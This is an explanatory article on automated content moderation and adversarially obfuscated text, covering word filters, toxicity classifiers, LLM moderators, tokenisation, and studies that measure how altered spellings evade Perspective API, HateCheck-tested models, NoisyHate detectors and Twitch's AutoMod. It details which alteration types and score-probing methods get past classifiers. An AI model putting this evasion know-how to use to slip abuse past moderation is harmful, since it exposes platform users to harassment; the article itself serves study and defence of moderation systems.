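# Automated Content Moderation and Adversarially Obfuscated Text

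## What is obfuscated text, and how does automated moderation read a post?

Content moderation means finding posts, comments and messages that break a platform's rules and deciding what to do about them. Large platforms receive far more text than people can check, so software checks it first, and often no person checks it afterwards. This gives people who want to post prohibited material a reason to obfuscate it. Obfuscated text is text that someone has altered so that a human reader can still understand it but an automated filter may misclassify it. A perturbation is a single alteration, such as a repeated, dropped or replaced character. "Idiot" written as "id10t" contains two perturbations.

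Text obfuscation is older than social media. Users of bulletin boards in the 1980s replaced letters with digits in a style called leetspeak, by one account to get past the operators' word filters. Those filters could only match strings. Today's moderation software is more varied, and an altered spelling affects each part of it differently.

### One post, from submission to decision

A user submits the comment "You are an idiot." to a platform that bans personal insults. The platform first runs the check that needs the least computation, a word filter, which searches the comment for strings on a list of banned words. If "idiot" is on the list, the filter blocks the comment or replaces the word with asterisks. In this example, the operator has left "idiot" off the list because too many people use the word about themselves.

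The comment then goes to a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to score text for a category such as toxicity. A passage quoted in a GitHub discussion, apparently from the documentation of the scoring service Perspective API, uses this same sentence as its example. The sentence scores 0.8 for toxicity, an estimate that eight people in ten would perceive it as toxic. The score doesn't measure severity, so a comment that scores 0.8 need not be nastier than one that scores 0.6.

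To act on a score, the platform has to choose a threshold, above which the system flags a text, removes it or sends it to review. In the same GitHub discussion, the person answering suggested starting at 0.7 and adjusting the threshold according to which kind of error the user can better tolerate. Our comment scores above 0.7. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system that then determines whether to delete it, demote it or send it to a human review team. A platform could remove everything above 0.95, queue everything between 0.7 and 0.95 for a person, and publish the rest.

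Moderators on the social network Bluesky can remove a post, hide it, or attach a warning to it. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) infers whether a person or a machine applied a label from how long the label took to appear. Labels that appear at scale within seconds are likely automated, while those that take hours or days were probably applied by people. Outsiders have little other evidence apart from the platform's own transparency reports.

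A post can still be reviewed after it is published. Meta's *How review teams work* describes human reviewers who take over when the technology has missed something or needs more input. Each reviewer has a queue of posts to judge one by one. A reader can start this process by reporting a post. But Meta also uses software to process user reports, and when the software can analyse the post, it either acts or takes no action, without human review.

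If the user posts the comment again as "You are an id10t", a word filter that lists only the normal spelling finds no match. The classifier splits the text into tokens, units that are often pieces of words, and the unfamiliar spelling may produce pieces that rarely appeared in insults in its training data. Suppose the score drops from 0.8 to 0.5. The later stages work as designed, but because the score is wrong, the comment goes live and no reviewer sees it unless somebody complains.

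How far the score has to fall depends on where the platform sets the threshold. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) quotes Mark Zuckerberg's announcement of 7 January 2025 that Meta would tune its filters to "require much higher confidence before taking down content". With a higher threshold, the filters remove fewer innocent posts, but a smaller drop in the score is enough to keep a prohibited post online.

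### Word filters, classifiers and LLM moderators

A word filter checks a string of characters against a list and returns a match or no match. It doesn't use context, so a crude filter for "butt" also matches "butter". Some filters remove spaces and punctuation before comparing, which catches "i.d.i.o.t" but also creates false matches across the boundary between two harmless words. Word filters are attractive because an operator can see exactly why one matched and can add a new spelling in a minute, though each new spelling needs its own entry.

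A classifier assigns a text a score for each category it has learned. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists separate scores for insults, profanity, threats, identity attacks and sexually explicit language alongside the main toxicity score, and defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. The classifier does not receive the platform's written rules as input. It learns them only through the labels people put on its training examples, so a rule change or a new slang term usually requires new labels and more training. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, a survey by Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), describes this dependence on thousands of hand-labelled examples as slow and expensive, and notes that such models may catch a specific insult but miss sarcasm or a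 veiled reference.

An LLM moderator is a large language model given a policy and a text and asked whether the text breaks the policy. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe the format they used at Meta in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*. The prompt contains an instruction, the policy and the content. Their example also includes the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts, which is much more than a typical text classifier receives. The model returns written reasoning, a label (violation or no violation) and a probability for that label.

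Liu and colleagues therefore still use a threshold, which they set on a separate batch of labelled examples at whatever level meets the platform's error targets. They also found a problem specific to models that reason before they answer. The reasoning has usually settled the label by the time the model produces it, so the probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1. With so few scores in the middle, moving the threshold changes few decisions. One of their remedies is to have the model reason through the same post several times and average the results.

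Unlike the other methods, this one puts the written policy in the prompt, so an operator can reword a rule without collecting a new set of labels. Kath and colleagues judge that running a large reasoning model on every post is often too slow and expensive for a big platform, so operators tend to keep it for cases that cheaper models cannot settle. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) claims that the company's newer systems can understand fast-changing code words, emoji meanings and slang. The results it reports with that claim concern scams, sexual solicitation and impersonation, and none of them measures performance on obfuscated text.

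### The families of obfuscation

The simplest kind of obfuscation is changed spelling, in which the writer repeats, drops, adds or swaps letters. *ContiGuard* (Kang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives "iiiddioot" as an example of repetition. Another kind uses look-alike characters, replacing a letter with a digit, a symbol or a similar letter from another alphabet, as in "id10t". A third kind keeps the original letters but inserts symbols or spaces between them. *Countering Malicious Content Moderation Evasion in Online Social Networks* (2022) records "V.A.C.U.N.A", from the Spanish for "vaccine", among the forms that circulated with misinformation about COVID-19.

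Sound-alike spelling changes how a word is written but lets readers recognise it by its sound, as in "droogs" for "drugs", an example from *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024). Finally, coded language uses ordinary-looking words or symbols that carry a prohibited meaning for those who know the code. For example, anti-vaccination groups on Facebook renamed themselves "dance party" and "dinner party".

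These families overlap, and researchers divide them differently. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) distinguishes seven strategies, including abbreviation, emoji and paraphrase. Writers also combine strategies within a single word. The distinction between altered spellings and code words matters for everything that follows. A respelled or punctuated word usually isn't in any dictionary, so software can at least detect that it is unusual. A code word such as "dinner party" gives no such signal because it is made of ordinary words. Fillies and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4o-mini to reconstruct altered words in twenty sentences of COVID-19 misinformation. It recovered most respelled terms, however many there were, but when a sentence contained a single code word, it succeeded in only 40% of cases.

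A human-written perturbation is an alteration that researchers collected from real users' posts, not one that a program generated. Programs are convenient for building tests because they can produce any amount of altered text. Ye and Le (2023) instead built the *NoisyHate* test set from real posts, arguing that generated perturbations do not necessarily capture all the traits of human-written ones.

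### Where "algospeak" came from

Much of this is popularly called algospeak, a blend of "algorithm" and "-speak" that seems to date from 2021. Taylor Lorenz brought the term to a wide public in a Washington Post article on 8 April 2022. Language Log's *Algospeak* reproduces an extract in which Lorenz applies it to code words and phrases, such as "unalive" for "dead", that users adopt so that moderation systems will not remove their posts or rank them lower. A post can fit this definition without breaking a rule. For example, someone mourning a friend may write "unalive" because they worry about how the software will treat the word "dead".

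Fillies and colleagues define the term technically as modifying the surface of an expression so that its intended audience can still recover the meaning but a fully automated system is less likely to detect it. They point out that this reverses the usual purpose of a secret language, which is to keep other people out. The need to be understood also limits evasion, because the more a writer alters a message, the fewer readers can follow it, and beyond some point most of the audience is lost. They place coded language past that point, though a group with a long shared history can sustain far heavier alteration than strangers can. In Scientific American's *The Internet Is Making Us Fluent in Algospeak*, the linguist Adam Aleksic, who wrote a book on the subject, uses the word more broadly for any language change that social media platforms drive.

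### Evasion, typos and ordinary creativity

Most odd spelling online has nothing to do with moderation. People mistype, stretch "so" into "sooooo" for emphasis, write "gr8" to save keystrokes, and spell words as they pronounce them. *Countering Malicious Content Moderation Evasion in Online Social Networks* treats internet slang and dialect as the natural product of short forms that make communication easier, and contrasts them with camouflage that a writer adopts on purpose to avoid moderation. The contrast is sound, but it depends on the writer's intention. The characters alone don't show whether "idoit" is a typo or an attempt to evade moderation.

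A moderator therefore has to decide separately whether the writer altered the text to avoid a filter and whether its meaning breaks a rule. A threat can break the rules without any disguise, and a TikTok user who writes "leg booty" for "LGBT" is disguising a word that the rules allow. That example also comes from *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities*, which asked people which of these techniques they had used in their own posts and how well they thought each one worked. A system that treats every strange spelling as a violation will flag such people along with abusers.

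### Counting the errors

Meta says that moderation technology that is too aggressive removes millions of posts that broke no rule, while technology that is not aggressive enough lets through slightly changed copies of prohibited content. Researchers measure both kinds of error. The counts below are made up for a system that has processed 10,000 posts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
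| Violating posts | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Permitted posts | 100 | 9,700 | 9,800 |
| Total | 250 | 9,750 | 10,000 |

The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of violating texts that the system fails to flag, here 50 of 200, or 25%. Recall is the share of violating texts that it flags, 150 of 200, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of permitted texts that it wrongly flags, 100 of 9,800, or about 1%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are violations, 150 of 250, or 60%.

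Even with a false-positive rate of 1%, two in five flagged posts in this example are permitted ones, because permitted posts outnumber violating ones by 49 to 1. If the platform raises the threshold, the system might flag only 120 posts, 110 of them correctly. Precision would rise to 92%, but the miss rate would also rise, to 45%. Changing the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires a model that better separates violating posts from permitted ones.

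An average miss rate can also hide how poorly a system detects obfuscated text. Suppose that 40 of the 200 violating posts were obfuscated and that the system, at its original threshold, missed 30 of them. It would then have missed 75% of the obfuscated posts and 12.5% of the 160 posts in plain spelling, while its overall miss rate would still be 25%.

### What an evader can find out

How hard a system is to evade depends partly on what attackers can learn about it. The US standards institute NIST (2025) sorts attacks on machine-learning systems by the attacker's knowledge. At one extreme, a white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its training data. An ordinary social network user is close to the other extreme, the black-box case, with little or no knowledge of how the model works.

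Some evaders observe nothing useful. They copy a spelling because others use it, and if the platform quietly demotes the post, they may never learn that it failed. Others can see whether the post stays up or disappears, and NIST calls attacks that rely on this outcome "decision-based". In a "score-based" attack, the evader also obtains the model's confidence, as anyone can by submitting text to a public scoring service. The score is much more informative than the decision. If a change lowers a post's score from 0.95 to 0.75 and the threshold is 0.7, an evader who sees only the decision learns that the change failed but not that it nearly worked. Hiding the score does not fully protect a model, because attackers can also, according to NIST, develop altered examples on a different model that they can inspect and then use them against the target.

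## Why does a changed spelling fool a model but not a reader?

A classifier calculates its score from numbers that stand for tokens, not from letters. Changing one letter can change several tokens, so a post that looks almost the same to a reader can give the model quite different input.

### From letters to tokens

Developers have built many toxicity classifiers on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Its tokeniser, WordPiece, has a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 entries. *Neural Models for Offensive Language Detection* (2021) reports that 80% of them are whole words and the rest are pieces of words. According to Hugging Face's *Tokenization algorithms*, the tokeniser keeps common words whole and splits rare or unknown words into pieces.

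WordPiece systems usually split text in two steps. According to Google Research's *A Fast WordPiece Tokenization System*, they first cut the text at spaces and punctuation marks. Then, for each resulting word, they find the longest vocabulary entry that matches its beginning, cut that off, and repeat the search on what is left. Hugging Face's *WordPiece tokenization* demonstrates this second step with a tiny vocabulary. "Hugs" becomes "hug" and "s", but "bugs" becomes "b", "u" and "gs", so the two words share no tokens even though they differ by only one letter.

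The same procedure applies to a mild insult. The split below is hypothetical and assumes a vocabulary that contains "stupid" but not "pid".

| Text | After the cut at punctuation | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| stupid | stupid | stupid |
| st\*pid | st, \*, pid | st, \*, pi, d |

The asterisk does more damage than a wrong letter would, because the tokeniser treats it as punctuation and handles the two halves of the word separately. But a wrong letter is often enough to change how a word is split. *Noisy Text Data* (2020) shows BERT splitting "natuee", a typo for "nature", into "nat", "ue" and "e". *CharBERT* (2020) reports that when one random character was removed from each noun in a dataset, about 78% of the nouns were split into completely different pieces.

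A classifier can learn to recognize a word even when it is split into pieces. *Lone Pine at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021) reports that BERT splits the correctly spelled "moron" into "mo" and "ron". A classifier can still learn that "mo" followed by "ron" is an insult if its training data contains enough examples.

Subword tokenisation improved how models handle misspelled abuse. A model with a whole-word vocabulary replaces every unfamiliar spelling with the same "unknown" marker, and so loses the word. The hate-speech detection paper *HABERTOR* (2020) lists intentionally misspelled abusive words among the rare words that WordPiece, a subword tokeniser, handles better. The pieces of "stupidd", for instance, may still include "stupid".

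### From tokens to a score

Each vocabulary entry has its own vector, a list of numbers (768 in the smaller standard version of BERT) that the model learned during training. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar vectors, so "stupid" is probably close to "dumb". The model learned the vector for the token "st" from other uses, such as the abbreviations for "saint" and "street", so it starts out with little connection to either insult.

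The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which calculate how much the vector for one token should draw on the vectors of the others. Attention allows "not" to change the effect of "stupid" later in a sentence. It could also allow a model to combine "st", "\*", "pi" and "d" into something resembling "stupid", if training has taught it to.

The last part of the classifier reduces the result to a single number, *z*, and converts it into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Suppose, with invented numbers, that "stupid" adds 3.4 to *z* and the rest of the comment adds −2.0. Then *z* is 1.4 and the score is 0.80, above a threshold of 0.7. If the pieces of the altered word add only 0.9, *z* falls to −1.1 and the score to 0.25, below the threshold. A real model doesn't add up separate contributions like this, because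 attention mixes information from different words, but weaker evidence from the insult still lowers the score.

A reader starts from the shapes on the screen, and "st\*pid" keeps most of the shape of "stupid". In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked two people to identify Chinese characters from altered forms with no surrounding text, and the two participants got 99.13% right. The figure is high partly because the researchers had kept only alterations that they judged recoverable. Readers also use visual information that is never converted into tokens. In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) found that people readily recognise some harmful content from its visual presentation, while automated moderation systems, which mostly process tokenised text, fail to detect it.

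### How much damage one character does

*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) compared random character changes with deleted words across five families of tokenisers. Changing one character disturbed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while deleting a whole word disturbed only 1.0 to 1.7 because the neighbouring words kept their tokens. A reader would lose much more from the missing word than from the changed character.

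The size of the effect depends on the tokeniser. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenisers, found that those which keep more words whole as single tokens tend to be more vulnerable to typos than those which use smaller pieces, because a typo can split those familiar words. Tao and colleagues found that nine models responded differently to character changes, and that the differences shrank by roughly half among models with the same tokeniser. So a spelling that gets past one platform's classifier may not get past another's, even if both were trained on similar data.

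The number of broken tokens explains only part of the effect. When Tao and colleagues compared edits that disturbed the same number of tokens, removing a word shifted the model's internal representation about three times as much as changing characters did. The pieces of a misspelled word evidently preserve part of its meaning. The study measured sentence similarity and next-word prediction on English text with random errors, whereas people trying to get an insult past a filter choose deliberately which characters to change.

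Large language models cope with broken words better than this account might suggest. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) tested three open models on text split into single characters and found that they can reassemble whole words internally. The ability seems to come late in training. In *Broken Tokens?* (2025), models trained only to predict text produced gibberish when their input was split this way, but they could handle it after further training on example instructions and answers. Both experiments, however, changed only where the tokeniser cut the words. Every letter was still correct and in order, which isn't true of "st\*pid".

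### Spellings the model has rarely met

*Neural Word Decomposition Models for Abusive Language Detection* (2019) reports that BERT was trained on books and English Wikipedia. Spellings such as "st\*pid" are rare in an encyclopedia. Developers then train BERT to classify toxicity using labelled comments, which contain more altered insults, but in many different spellings. If a writer can replace any one letter of a six-letter word with any of ten symbols, there are 60 possible spellings. Replacing two letters gives another 1,500. Even a large training set will contain most of these once or not at all, whereas it may contain "stupid" thousands of times.

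Training on unusual forms helps, as expected if rarity is part of the cause. When *CharacterBERT* (2020) added misspellings to both the training and test portions of a medical dataset, both models in the experiment became more robust, although the one that builds words from characters kept an advantage. Tao and colleagues further trained several large language models on noisy text. They then replaced 10% of the characters in a set of sentences and measured how far the models' predictions moved, on a scale where 0 means no change. The average change was 0.30 without the extra training and 0.17 with it.

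Neither result separates unfamiliar spellings from unfamiliar splits, since a misspelling produces both. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) comes closer, reporting that training a model on varied splits of its text can substantially improve its robustness to unusual tokenisation. This works even when the text contains no misspellings, so at least some of the damage comes from the model having seen each word split in only one way.

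### A few words carry most of the evidence

Misspelling "the" hardly affects a toxicity classifier's score. But people who obfuscate text alter the word most likely to get the post removed, which is usually the word the score depends on most.

Part of this dependence comes from how people collect and label training data. Abuse is rare in a random sample of comments, so researchers often search for it by keyword. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, a 2022 survey, lists this practice, along with missing context and human bias, among the reasons classifiers learn misleading associations between single words and toxicity. According to *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), the raters who label comments may also take a swear word as a quick sign of toxicity, even when they would judge the comment differently after a careful reading. A model trained on their labels can learn the same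 shortcut.

A changed spelling can also make a model flag harmless text. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) describes how this can happen when an experiment cuts a text off after a fixed number of tokens. The cut may fall in the middle of a harmless word, and if the remaining letters spell a rude one, a toxicity classifier may flag the text.

*Adv-BERT* (2020) measured how much it matters which word is misspelled, using a BERT model that classified text as positive or negative. The researchers ranked words by how much small changes in each word's vector affected the model's error, then inserted typos.

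| Typos inserted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 92.9% |
| One, in the most informative word | 69.0% |
| One, in a random word | 86.1% |
| One, in the least informative word | 91.7% |
| Ten, in the least informative words | 83.9% |

In a sentiment analysis test of an old model, ten typos in unimportant words lowered accuracy less than one typo in the most important word. Guessing between the task's two possible answers would give about 50% accuracy, so that single typo removed more than half of the model's advantage over chance. Newer systems show a similar but weaker pattern in moderation. Wang and colleagues found that altering the decisive words in Chinese posts lowered language models' accuracy by 4.4 points, compared with 2.1 points for altering the other words.

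When a classifier cannot recognise the decisive word, it has to classify the comment from the remaining words, which may be as bland as "you are so". *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* notes that classifiers already tend to miss toxicity without swear words. Altering an insult therefore makes them likely to miss the kind of abuse that they otherwise detect best.

### Looking for the weak point inside the classifier

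In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) tried to locate the parts of a classifier that produce these errors. They trained BERT on two English datasets. Jigsaw contains Wikipedia comments, some labeled with the demographic groups they mention, and ToxiGen contains statements that the language model GPT-3 generated about 13 minority groups. They also used Jigsaw to test an existing classifier built on RoBERTa, a variant of BERT.

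A program with full access to the classifier produced the altered texts by replacing words with near-equivalents until the classifier's answer changed. Because the program swapped words rather than misspelling them, the study bears only indirectly on obfuscated spelling. The attack was very effective on ToxiGen, where many of the toxic statements contain no obvious insult.

| Classifier and data | Accuracy on original texts | Accuracy under attack |
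|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 92.85% | 78.55% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 93.4% | 46.5% |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 84.5% | 2.8% |

In one example, the program changed "observations" to "terms" in a comment that likened someone's remarks to those of "most imbeciles". The classifier changed its label from toxic to non-toxic, even though the insult was still there and correctly spelled. Reliance on a few decisive words therefore can't be the whole explanation, because changing the words around them can also change the result.

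The researchers then switched off one attention head at a time by setting its output to zero, and measured accuracy on the original and altered texts. They called a head crucial if switching it off sharply lowered accuracy on the original texts, and vulnerable if doing so reduced the classifier's error on the altered texts. On Jigsaw, switching off one crucial head in the first layer cut accuracy on the original texts by 24%. Switching off either of two vulnerable heads, one in the first layer and one in the second, raised accuracy on the altered texts by 8–9% and lowered accuracy on the originals comparatively little.

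Furniturewala and Zubiaga conclude that the heads a classifier needs are distinct from the ones an attack exploits, so a developer could easily suppress the exploited ones. Their evidence that the repair is easy is weaker than their evidence that the heads differ. The attack program had tuned its word swaps to the intact classifier, and many of the altered texts may have only just crossed the line between toxic and non-toxic, so almost any change to the classifier could push some of them back. A stronger test would be to rerun the attack on the modified classifier and see whether it finds new swaps that work as well.

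The benefit also differed between demographic groups. For each group in ToxiGen, the researchers switched off the head whose removal helped most on altered texts about that group. Accuracy rose by 51.35% for texts about women but by only 29.83% for texts about Muslims. Some early layers were vulnerable for every group, while most heads in layer 9 were vulnerable only for texts about Asian and Mexican people. In the Jigsaw classifier, one head in layer 10 was specifically vulnerable for texts about bisexual people. Choosing which head to suppress by its average effect could therefore leave the classifier almost as easy to fool as before on posts about some groups.

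## How much obfuscated abuse do trained classifiers and commercial filters miss?

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective API in 2017, and researchers began testing it against altered spellings almost at once. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues report in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (2026) that the API processed 500 million requests a day at its peak, and that publishers including the New York Times built it into their comment systems.

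### Perspective API from 2017 to 2026

The launch came with a demonstration website that showed the toxicity score of any phrase a visitor typed. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017), Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues took nine toxic phrases from the site's examples and altered the insulting words by repeating a letter, swapping two letters, putting a full stop inside a word or spacing its letters out. These changes lowered the phrases' scores from between 79% and 91% to between 2% and 20%, about as low as the scores of harmless phrases.

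The attacker finds alterations like these by trying one change after another until the score falls. The same study found the service somewhat robust to random changes in toxic words, so the experiment shows that someone who can see the score can find a spelling that gets through, not that any misspelling will. A change that lowered the score of one phrase was also likely to work on the same word in other phrases, so an evader can often reuse it.

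The service also overrated a denied insult. Changing "you're an idiot" to "you're not an idiot" lowered the score only from 84% to 73%. It relied on the single word "idiot", which is also why it underrated the misspelled insult.

Jigsaw updated the model, and *All You Need is "Love"* (2018) reported a year later that the published examples no longer worked as well. In 2022 Ye and Le retested four altered phrases from earlier studies, two of them from Hosseini and colleagues.

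| Altered word | Original study, normal spelling | Original study, altered | 2022, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| "idiiot" | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| "mo.ron" | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| A politician's name in look-alike letters | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| A swear word with one wrong letter | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

By 2022, these spellings mostly no longer evaded detection. With a threshold of 0.7, a platform would have caught three of the four. The model may not have learned to recognize altered spellings in general, because the examples had been public for years and Jigsaw could have added them to its training data. The retest also lacks a 2022 score for the same phrases in normal spelling. If "idiot" scored 0.95 by then, the extra letter still lowered the score, though by much less than before.

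The two columns of altered scores are also hard to compare because they come from different versions of the model. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw retrained it without publishing a changelog or letting users stay on an older version. When other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard collection of test sentences, with a later version, the number of sentences that counted as toxic fell by 49%. A drop probably doesn't explain why the altered insults scored higher in 2022, but it does show that scores could change a lot for reasons unrelated to spelling. Hartmann and colleagues also argue that a score of 0.8 doesn't mean eight in ten people would find a comment toxic, as is commonly assumed, because Jigsaw scaled the scores to an artificial dataset in which half the comments are toxic.

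The API is due to run until 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that the company would accept new usage requests only until February 2026 and will not directly help users move to another tool. Researchers can still study the Perspective scores that Hartmann and colleagues have released for 5.9 million texts, but after the closure nobody outside Jigsaw will be able to test how the model scores a new spelling.

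### HateCheck's spelling tests

Nine hand-picked phrases can prove that a classifier has a weakness, but not how often it fails. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is a larger and more systematic test. It contains 3,728 short English statements in 29 sets, each testing one ability, such as recognising a threat or telling an insult from a quotation of one. The researchers chose these abilities after reviewing earlier work and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. They wrote most of the statements as templates and filled in the names of seven groups of people. Five annotators then checked each statement.

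Five of the 29 groups contain hateful statements with altered spelling, such as "I haet" followed by the name of a group of people. In December 2020 and January 2021 the researchers ran the whole set through two BERT classifiers, which they had trained on different collections of tweets, and two commercial systems, Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. For Perspective they used the "identity attack" score with a threshold of 0.5. The table below gives miss rates calculated from the study's accuracy figures for hateful statements.

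| Statements | BERT, 25,000 tweets | BERT, 100,000 tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open hatred, normal spelling | 11.4% | 9.3% | 1.4% | 92.1% |
| Swapped letters | 30.1% | 41.4% | 11.3% | 88.7% |
| Missing letters | 40.7% | 52.1% | 25.7% | 100% |
| Missing spaces between words | 31.9% | 48.9% | 19.9% | 86.5% |
| Added spaces within words | 56.1% | 62.4% | 26.0% | 77.5% |
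| Digits for letters | 52.0% | 56.1% | 31.8% | 83.8% |

Perspective did best in every row, but nearly four years after the first demonstration, it missed almost a third of the statements with digits in place of letters. The BERT classifiers missed more than half of the statements in several tests. SiftNinja missed nine in ten statements even when they were spelled plainly, so its results can't be used to judge the effect of altered spelling.

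Classifiers may catch some obfuscated abuse by accident. The name of the targeted group usually stays in normal spelling, and a classifier that reacts to the name can flag "I haet" correctly without recognising "haet". The BERT model with the smaller training set flagged 79% of neutral statements such as "I live with two" members of a group, so its miss rates on altered spelling probably make it look better at recognising altered words than it is. This is less of a concern for Perspective, which flagged 16% of the neutral statements, although it also flagged 46% of positive ones such as "I love" followed by a group's name.

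Röttger and colleagues caution against treating a good result as proof of general ability, because passing one of their tests shows only that a system lacks one specific weakness. The tests are also fixed, so they can't include spellings that people invent later.

*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) repeated the same tests with LLM moderators in place of trained classifiers. It gave three language models various definitions of hate speech and averaged their errors. On statements with added spaces, the error rate was 7.8% for Llama-3, 24.8% for Flan-T5 and 33.0% for Mistral. On statements with digits for letters, it was 5.9%, 22.2% and 27.0%. Llama-3 missed few of these statements, but it also wrongly flagged 94% of the statements that quote hate speech in order to condemn it. A model that flags text so readily will catch many altered insults whether or not it can interpret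 the altered spelling. Flan-T5 and Mistral, though much newer than the 2020 version of Perspective, had error rates about as high on altered spellings.

### NoisyHate and the spellings people really use

HateCheck's creators devised its spellings themselves, whereas Ye and Le collected those in *NoisyHate* from social media. They began with about 2 million public comments from the Civil Comments platform, already labelled for toxicity, and cleaned them until about 132,000 remained. To decide which word to alter, they trained a BERT classifier, hid each word of a comment in turn and measured how much the classifier's confidence changed. They then used a program that groups words by sound and spelling to find a variant that somebody had posted, and replaced the most important word with it.

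The comments and the altered spellings are both real, but a program inserted the spellings into comments that people had written with normal spelling. The test therefore can't capture anything else people do to avoid a filter, such as altering several words at once or rephrasing the sentence around them.

The researchers sorted the alterations into five types:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Repeated characters | "stuppppid" |
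| Dropped characters | "stupd" |
| Digits or symbols for letters | "5tupid" |
| Mixed capitals | "sTuPId" |
| Capitals that pick out a second word | "repubLIEcans" |

Repeated characters dominated the variants that the program found, so the researchers gave the rarer types a higher chance of selection. The resulting set is more varied than a random sample of posts would be, so the average miss rate on it does not estimate the rate for all altered spellings on a platform, where repetition may be far more common.

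This produced 2,120 candidate sentences. Five paid workers compared each one with its original, so that the test would not count failures on gibberish as missed abuse. They clicked on the altered word to show they had found it, then judged how well it could stand in for the normal spelling. Discarding the work of people who clicked on the wrong word left 1,707 sentences, of which 1,339 passed the quality judgement. The workers rejected more than 30% of the sentences with dropped characters or symbols, but only about 11% of those in which capitals picked out a second word.

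Ye and Le published the dataset at a conference in June 2025. The detector results below come from their preprint and cover only toxic comments, with a threshold of 0.5.

Perspective missed 18.6% of the comments in normal spelling and 32.8% after a single word was altered. It was the weakest detector in the comparison on normal spelling, where the strongest, a RoBERTa classifier trained on tweets, missed only 8.5%. On altered spelling, Perspective was clearly the best, BERT came second, missing 44.3%, and RoBERTa did no better than BERT. RoBERTa's miss rate therefore rose by at least 36 percentage points, compared with 14 for Perspective. An operator who had chosen a detector by its accuracy on normal spelling would have chosen one of those most affected by the alteration.

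These figures may be too high because the researchers altered only comments in which one word noticeably affected a classifier's confidence, and changing that word should affect such comments more than most. They could also be too low, because the fairly low threshold of 0.5 reduces the average miss rate, and so does including mixed capitals such as "sTuPId", which don't fool any detector that converts its input to lower case.

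The set contains no permitted comments, so it can't measure false positives. A detector that flagged everything would get a perfect result. The best of the four spelling correctors that the researchers tried restored only about three-quarters of the altered words, so correcting the spelling first is only a partial remedy.

### An audit of Twitch's AutoMod

Twitch is a live video platform with a text chat beside each stream. Its moderation tool, AutoMod, holds messages that it classifies as harmful until the streamer or a moderator approves or rejects them. Streamers can set its strictness separately for several categories.

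Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, audited Twitch's AutoMod in December 2024 and January 2025. They chose Twitch from 43 large platforms partly because they could send hate speech to streams that nobody else would see. Each run used three automated accounts. One sent messages to the chat, another recorded the messages that appeared, and the third received Twitch's notices about messages AutoMod had held, including the category and the words responsible.

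Some messages turned up in neither place. Most of them contained particular slurs, and the researchers inferred that Twitch removes such messages with a platform-wide filter before AutoMod runs. Twitch also repeatedly banned the automated accounts, so the team had to create about 30 developer accounts. In all, they took more than 107,000 comments from four English datasets and sent about 300,000 messages.

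They set the filters for discrimination and slurs to maximum. AutoMod stopped 22% of the hateful messages, which is a miss rate of 78%.

| Source of messages | Hateful messages missed | Other messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Social media posts (SBIC) | 81% | 9% |
| Hate written to fool classifiers (DynaHate) | 59% | 41% |
| Model-written implicit hate (ToxiGen) | 93% | 2% |
| Implicit hate from Twitter (IHC) | 94% | 3% |
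| Overall | 78% | 16% |

Every annotator had marked the social media posts in the first row as offensive, so disagreement about borderline cases can't explain the 81%. A streamer couldn't have fixed the problem by choosing a stricter setting, because AutoMod caught 5.3% of the Twitter messages at its lowest level of filtering and only 6.4% at its highest.

Altered spelling explains little of this failure. In a separate check, a language model detected no swear words in 89.8% of the hateful messages that AutoMod had missed, which suggests that most of them expressed hate without the words the filter looks for. To test this, the researchers replaced the neutral names of groups in 110 missed posts with slurs for the same groups and sent the posts again. AutoMod caught all of them. It also made no use of the surrounding conversation, blocking the same 35 of 100 hateful messages whether or not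 harmless ones appeared in between.

For the spelling test, the researchers picked 50 sensitive words and phrases and had the language model GPT-4o write seven sentences for each, one with normal spelling and six with different alterations. AutoMod caught every sentence with normal spelling, but only 42% of those with sound-alike spellings, 22% of those with added spaces, 20% of those with added punctuation and 14% of those that combined several methods. It caught 4% (two of 50) when symbols replaced some of the letters and none when the letters were reversed, though many readers would also struggle to read the reversed text.

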